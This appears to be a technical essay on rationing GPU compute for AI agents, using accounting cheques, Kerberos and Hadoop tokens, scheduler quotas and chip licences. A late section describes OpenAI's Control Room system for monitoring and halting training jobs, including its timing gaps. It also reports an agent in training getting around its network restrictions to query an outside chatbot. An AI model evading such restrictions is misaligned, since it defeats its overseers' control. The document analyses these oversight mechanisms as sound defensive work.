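Neuman designed an accounting system to go with restricted proxies, which are credentials with conditions attached. An accounting server keeps accounts, each with a name, a list of who may use it, and balances in one or more currencies. A currency can be money or a resource such as disk blocks, CPU cycles or printer pages.

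The server enforces a quota by moving funds out of an account when a program takes a resource and moving them back when the program releases it. This works for disk space and would work for the number of GPUs an agent uses at once. Used GPU-hours can't be returned, so the laboratory needs two balances for run 812, perhaps eight GPUs at a time and 20 GPU-hours in total.

An agent can pay the cluster with a numbered cheque, which is a restricted proxy that only the cluster may use:

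1. The agent writes a cheque to the cluster for up to 12 GPU-hours.
2. The cluster runs the job, which uses nine.
3. The cluster presents the cheque to the accounting server and collects nine GPU-hours from the agent's account.
4. The accounting server remembers the cheque's number until the cheque expires, and rejects any other cheque with that number.

If an outside company owns the cluster, the cluster can endorse the cheque and deposit it with the company's own accounting server. That server marks the funds as uncollected, adds its own endorsement and forwards the cheque to the laboratory's server.

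Such a cheque can bounce, because nobody checks the balance before the job runs. Neuman leaves people to settle unpaid cheques outside the system, as they do with paper ones. That may be acceptable for money, which a debtor can pay later, but the laboratory can't recover GPU time that a job has already used.

Neuman's answer is a certified cheque, which reserves the amount first:

1. The agent writes the cheque and sends its number, payee and amount to the accounting server.
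2. The server puts a hold on that amount and returns a credential certifying that the account can cover it.
3. The agent gives the cluster the cheque, the credential and the job.
4. The cluster runs the job and presents the cheque. The accounting server finds it in a list of outstanding certified cheques and transfers the funds.

### A budget shared by two sub-agents

Suppose the agent investigating run 812 has 20 GPU-hours and starts two sub-agents, one to repeat a training stage and the other to test whether a faulty data file caused the failure. The laboratory could give each sub-agent a ticket with a quota restriction, which states a currency (here, GPU-hours) and a limit. If each ticket allows 10 GPU-hours, the sub-agents can't exceed the budget, but neither can use what the other leaves over. If each ticket allows 20, they can use 40 between them.

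With certified cheques, both can draw on one account:

| Event | Held | Spent | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The training sub-agent reserves 12 GPU-hours | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| The testing sub-agent asks for 10, and the server refuses | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| The testing sub-agent reserves 8 for a smaller test | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The training job ends after using 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
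| The test ends after using 8 | 0 | 17 | 3 |

The table assumes that the server releases any part of a hold that the job didn't use. The cluster must also stop the training job if it reaches 12 GPU-hours, which takes 90 minutes on eight GPUs, because the hold alone doesn't prevent the job from using more.

Reservations waste some of the budget when agents overestimate. If the training sub-agent had asked for the nine GPU-hours it needed, the testing sub-agent could have had its ten. Agents have a reason to ask for too much, because a job that hits its limit fails. The laboratory might therefore base each reservation on how long similar jobs have taken.

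The accounting server would be lightly loaded. About 1,500 agents start each hour. If each runs three jobs, with one message per job to reserve the time and another to collect it, the server receives two or three messages a second. During an outage, running jobs can continue within their reservations, but no new job can start.

### Spending the same budget twice

Suppose the laboratory has two GPU clusters, and the agent holds a ticket that both accept, with a quota of 20 GPU-hours. Each cluster verifies the ticket correctly, counts only the time the agent uses there and stops it at 20 hours, so the agent can use 40 in total. With k clusters and a quota of B GPU-hours, it can use up to k × B.

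Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the ticket is genuine at both clusters. Nor would the accept-once restriction, since each server remembers only the proxies that it has received itself. The clusters need some way to divide the budget or share a count:

| Method | Most the agent can use | Contact with a central service | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten GPU-hours at each cluster | 20 | None after the start | Up to ten may sit unused at the wrong cluster |
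| A reservation for each job | 20 | Before every job | No new jobs during an outage |
| Prepaid blocks of one GPU-hour | 20 | Once for each block | Up to one may sit unused at each cluster |
| Usage reports every five minutes | About 21.3 | Every five minutes | The agent can overspend slightly |

The last row assumes that the agent uses eight GPUs at each cluster. It could therefore exceed its compute limit by about 1.3 GPU-hours, the amount those GPUs use in total in the five minutes before the next reports arrive.

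Prepaid blocks resemble payments through the bank server in Amoeba, an earlier distributed operating system that Neuman compares with the cheque design. An Amoeba client moved funds into a server's account before requesting work, and the server worked until they ran out. Small blocks waste less of the budget but require more messages. For example, a job on eight GPUs uses up a one-GPU-hour block every seven and a half minutes.

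Every method except a fixed division needs a central count during the task. But the clusters consult it only once per job, block or report, so the laboratory can ration GPU time without sending the agent's 540 log searches through the same service. A policy service that checks every call also needs this count, because otherwise it would approve each job separately without checking the total.

### Jobs that start late or run long

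The training job in the example takes 68 minutes on eight GPUs. If it starts at 14:21, it ends at 15:29. By then the agent has finished and a one-hour ticket issued at 14:00 has expired. If the cluster is busy, the job may not start until 02:00.

A postdated Kerberos ticket would suit the queued job, but Neuman and colleagues limit its lifetime to the time left on the ticket-granting ticket used to request it. If the agent's ticket-granting ticket expires at 15:00 and the agent uses it at 14:20 to request a ticket starting at 02:00, the new ticket lasts only 40 minutes. It expires at 02:40, and the 68-minute job loses access before it can save its results.

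The agent can avoid this by asking for a ticket that is both postdated and renewable. That ticket can last the full hour, and the job's program can then renew it. Some services may still refuse it, because the specification lets them reject postdated tickets or accept them only for a certain time after the original login.

Renewal is awkward for a job that runs on many machines, because some program has to deliver the new ticket and session key to every machine before the old ticket expires.

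### What Hadoop added to Kerberos

Engineers at Yahoo met these problems in 2009, when they added Kerberos to Hadoop, open-source software that splits large data-processing jobs into tasks and runs them on many machines. *Integrating Kerberos into Apache Hadoop* (O'Malley, 2010) reports that Yahoo had 38,000 computers in about 20 Hadoop clusters and ran over a million jobs a month. The security system had to handle a job starting on 4,000 machines.

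The design, by O’Malley, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Hadoop Security Design*, uses Kerberos when a person submits a job but not when the job's tasks read files. Tasks use a delegation token instead:

1. The user logs in with Kerberos to the NameNode, the server that keeps the file permissions.
2. The user requests a delegation token and names the JobTracker, Hadoop's job scheduler, as the only party that may renew it.
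3. The scheduler gives the same token to every task in the job.
4. Each task proves to the NameNode that it has the token's secret part, without sending that part.
5. The scheduler renews the token while the job runs and can cancel it when the job ends.

The NameNode makes the secret part with HMAC, the function that macaroons use, from a master key and the token's identifier. The identifier contains the owner, the renewer, the issue date, a final date and a serial number. Renewal changes only an expiry time that the NameNode keeps in its own memory:

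new expiry = min(current time + renewal period, final date).

The tasks keep the same token, so nobody has to distribute a new one. By default, a job can run for up to seven days. The NameNode changes its master key every 24 hours and keeps the last seven days' keys so older tokens still work.

One reason for the design was load on the KDC. If a job passed its user's ticket-granting ticket to thousands of tasks, each task would have to request its own service ticket. If 4,000 tasks did so within ten seconds, the KDC would receive 400 requests a second, compared with 7 in the example laboratory. O'Malley and colleagues acknowledge that giving all the tasks one ready-made service ticket would also have avoided this load, but the standard Java library didn't support it.

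Later experience at Twitter suggests that an organisation can handle a load of this size. Poojary reports that adding Kerberos to Hadoop there brought hundreds of extra requests a second, which the KDC team handled easily by tuning the main server and adding replicas. Simpler renewal and less damage from theft are therefore at least as strong reasons to use delegation tokens as reducing the KDC's load. A stolen delegation token works only for Hadoop's file system, whereas a stolen ticket-granting ticket might give access to every service the user can reach.

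Anyone who gets the token can still act as the user throughout the file system, including on files the job never needed. A thief can't renew the token, but the scheduler keeps renewing it while the job runs.

Cancelling a delegation token takes effect immediately, because the NameNode looks up each token in its memory when a task authenticates. Loughran, in *Introducing Hadoop Tokens*, contrasts this with Kerberos, where the client simply hands its ticket to the service. But after a restart, the NameNode can't distinguish a cancelled token from one lost from memory, so the scheduler can revive either until its final date. O'Malley and colleagues accept this because a thief can't revive a token.

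Hadoop also uses tokens that services verify on their own. When a task opens a file, the NameNode, Hadoop's central server, checks the permissions and issues a short-lived token for each block of the file. The machines that store the blocks verify those tokens with a shared key, which changes every ten hours. The NameNode therefore checks permissions once per file instead of once per block. O'Malley and colleagues required that adding security slow a standard set of test jobs by no more than 3%.

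Delegation tokens don't limit how much compute a job uses, but the laboratory could tie their renewal to a budget. The scheduler could renew a job's token every ten minutes, and only if the job's account covers the next ten minutes of compute, which is 1.3 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. A job with an empty account would lose its access to data, and the scheduler could stop it.

### Quotas and spending caps in 2026

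Cluster schedulers already ration compute by counting usage centrally. Slurm, which many research clusters run, can limit the number of GPUs a group uses at once and its total GPU-minutes. It can also refuse to start a job unless the group's remaining allowance covers the whole run, which has the same effect as a certified cheque. Kubernetes, common in commercial data centres, has a built-in quota for the GPUs a team may request at once but none for GPU-hours.

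Companies that sell AI agents use central counts too. OpenAI's *Beyond rate limits* describes how the company controls use of its coding agent, Codex, and its video generator, Sora. For each request, the system works out how much use to allow and which allowance to charge. According to ZenML, it first checks the user's rate limit and turns to purchased credits only when that runs out. OpenAI considered outside billing platforms but built its own system, partly because it needed a count that was correct at the moment of each decision. A delayed count is good enough for monthly invoices, but it can't stop an agent from overspending before the count is updated.

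According to an OpenAI help page, Codex and the company's agents for office work share a single allowance on some plans. Customers therefore can't use the same allowance once in each product, but one agent stuck in a loop can use up what a customer's other agents need. A laboratory would want a separate limit for each task within the shared allowance.

### OpenAI's system for stopping jobs

A budget limits how much compute a job can use but doesn't stop a job that turns out to be dangerous while it still has hours left. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company contains its models during research, including through a central system for stopping them. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system is connected to every research job that generates model output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

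*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a training job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

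This is a per-call check that reuses saved answers. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the authorization step, and OpenAI is working to remove it. In 35 seconds, the example agent makes about nine calls, and a job on eight GPUs uses less than five GPU-minutes. With ten-minute tickets and a five-minute clock tolerance, the same job could use two GPU-hours after the laboratory withdrew its access.

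The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. If Control Room fails, or someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room returns. An attacker can't escape the check by disabling Control Room, but a fault in it can interrupt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model decides to stop the job. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. In such a case, deciding sooner saves much more time than halting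 the job faster.

### Proposals for chips that need licences

Some policy researchers propose putting the limit in the chip. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists "offline licensing" as one way to stop a buyer from using exported chips in a forbidden place or passing them to a forbidden user. Under such a scheme, an issuer would sign a licence for one chip, covering a set period or amount of computing. The chip would verify the signature without a network connection, count the time or computing used, and slow down or stop when the licence ran out, unless its owner had a new one.

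The licence would work much like a service ticket, since the issuer decides in advance and the chip checks offline. It would also prevent double spending, because only one chip accepts each licence and that chip keeps the count.

Related technology is already in use. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that iPhones have hardware that blocks unauthorized applications, and that Google uses hardware to verify remotely that its data-centre chips are uncompromised. Licensing AI chips is harder, because the owner may want to defeat the limit and can take the chip apart. A service that checks Kerberos tickets, by contrast, usually wants to keep intruders out.

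The rebuilding.tech proposal acknowledges that some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure, and that all of them need tamper protection and privacy safeguards. Longterm Wiki's *Hardware-Enabled Governance* summarises a RAND analysis that gives a timescale of five to ten years for licences based on a chip's proof of its own state. The wiki warns of serious privacy and abuse risks, and describes such mechanisms as suitable only for narrow purposes, like verifying export controls or detecting large training runs.

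A licence issuer could also shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licences, and a long outage at the issuer could do the same by accident. Longer licences would reduce that danger but would also let smuggled chips work for longer. These licences limit the chip's owner, not the programs that run on the chip, so the laboratory would still need its own accounts to divide the licensed hours among its agents.
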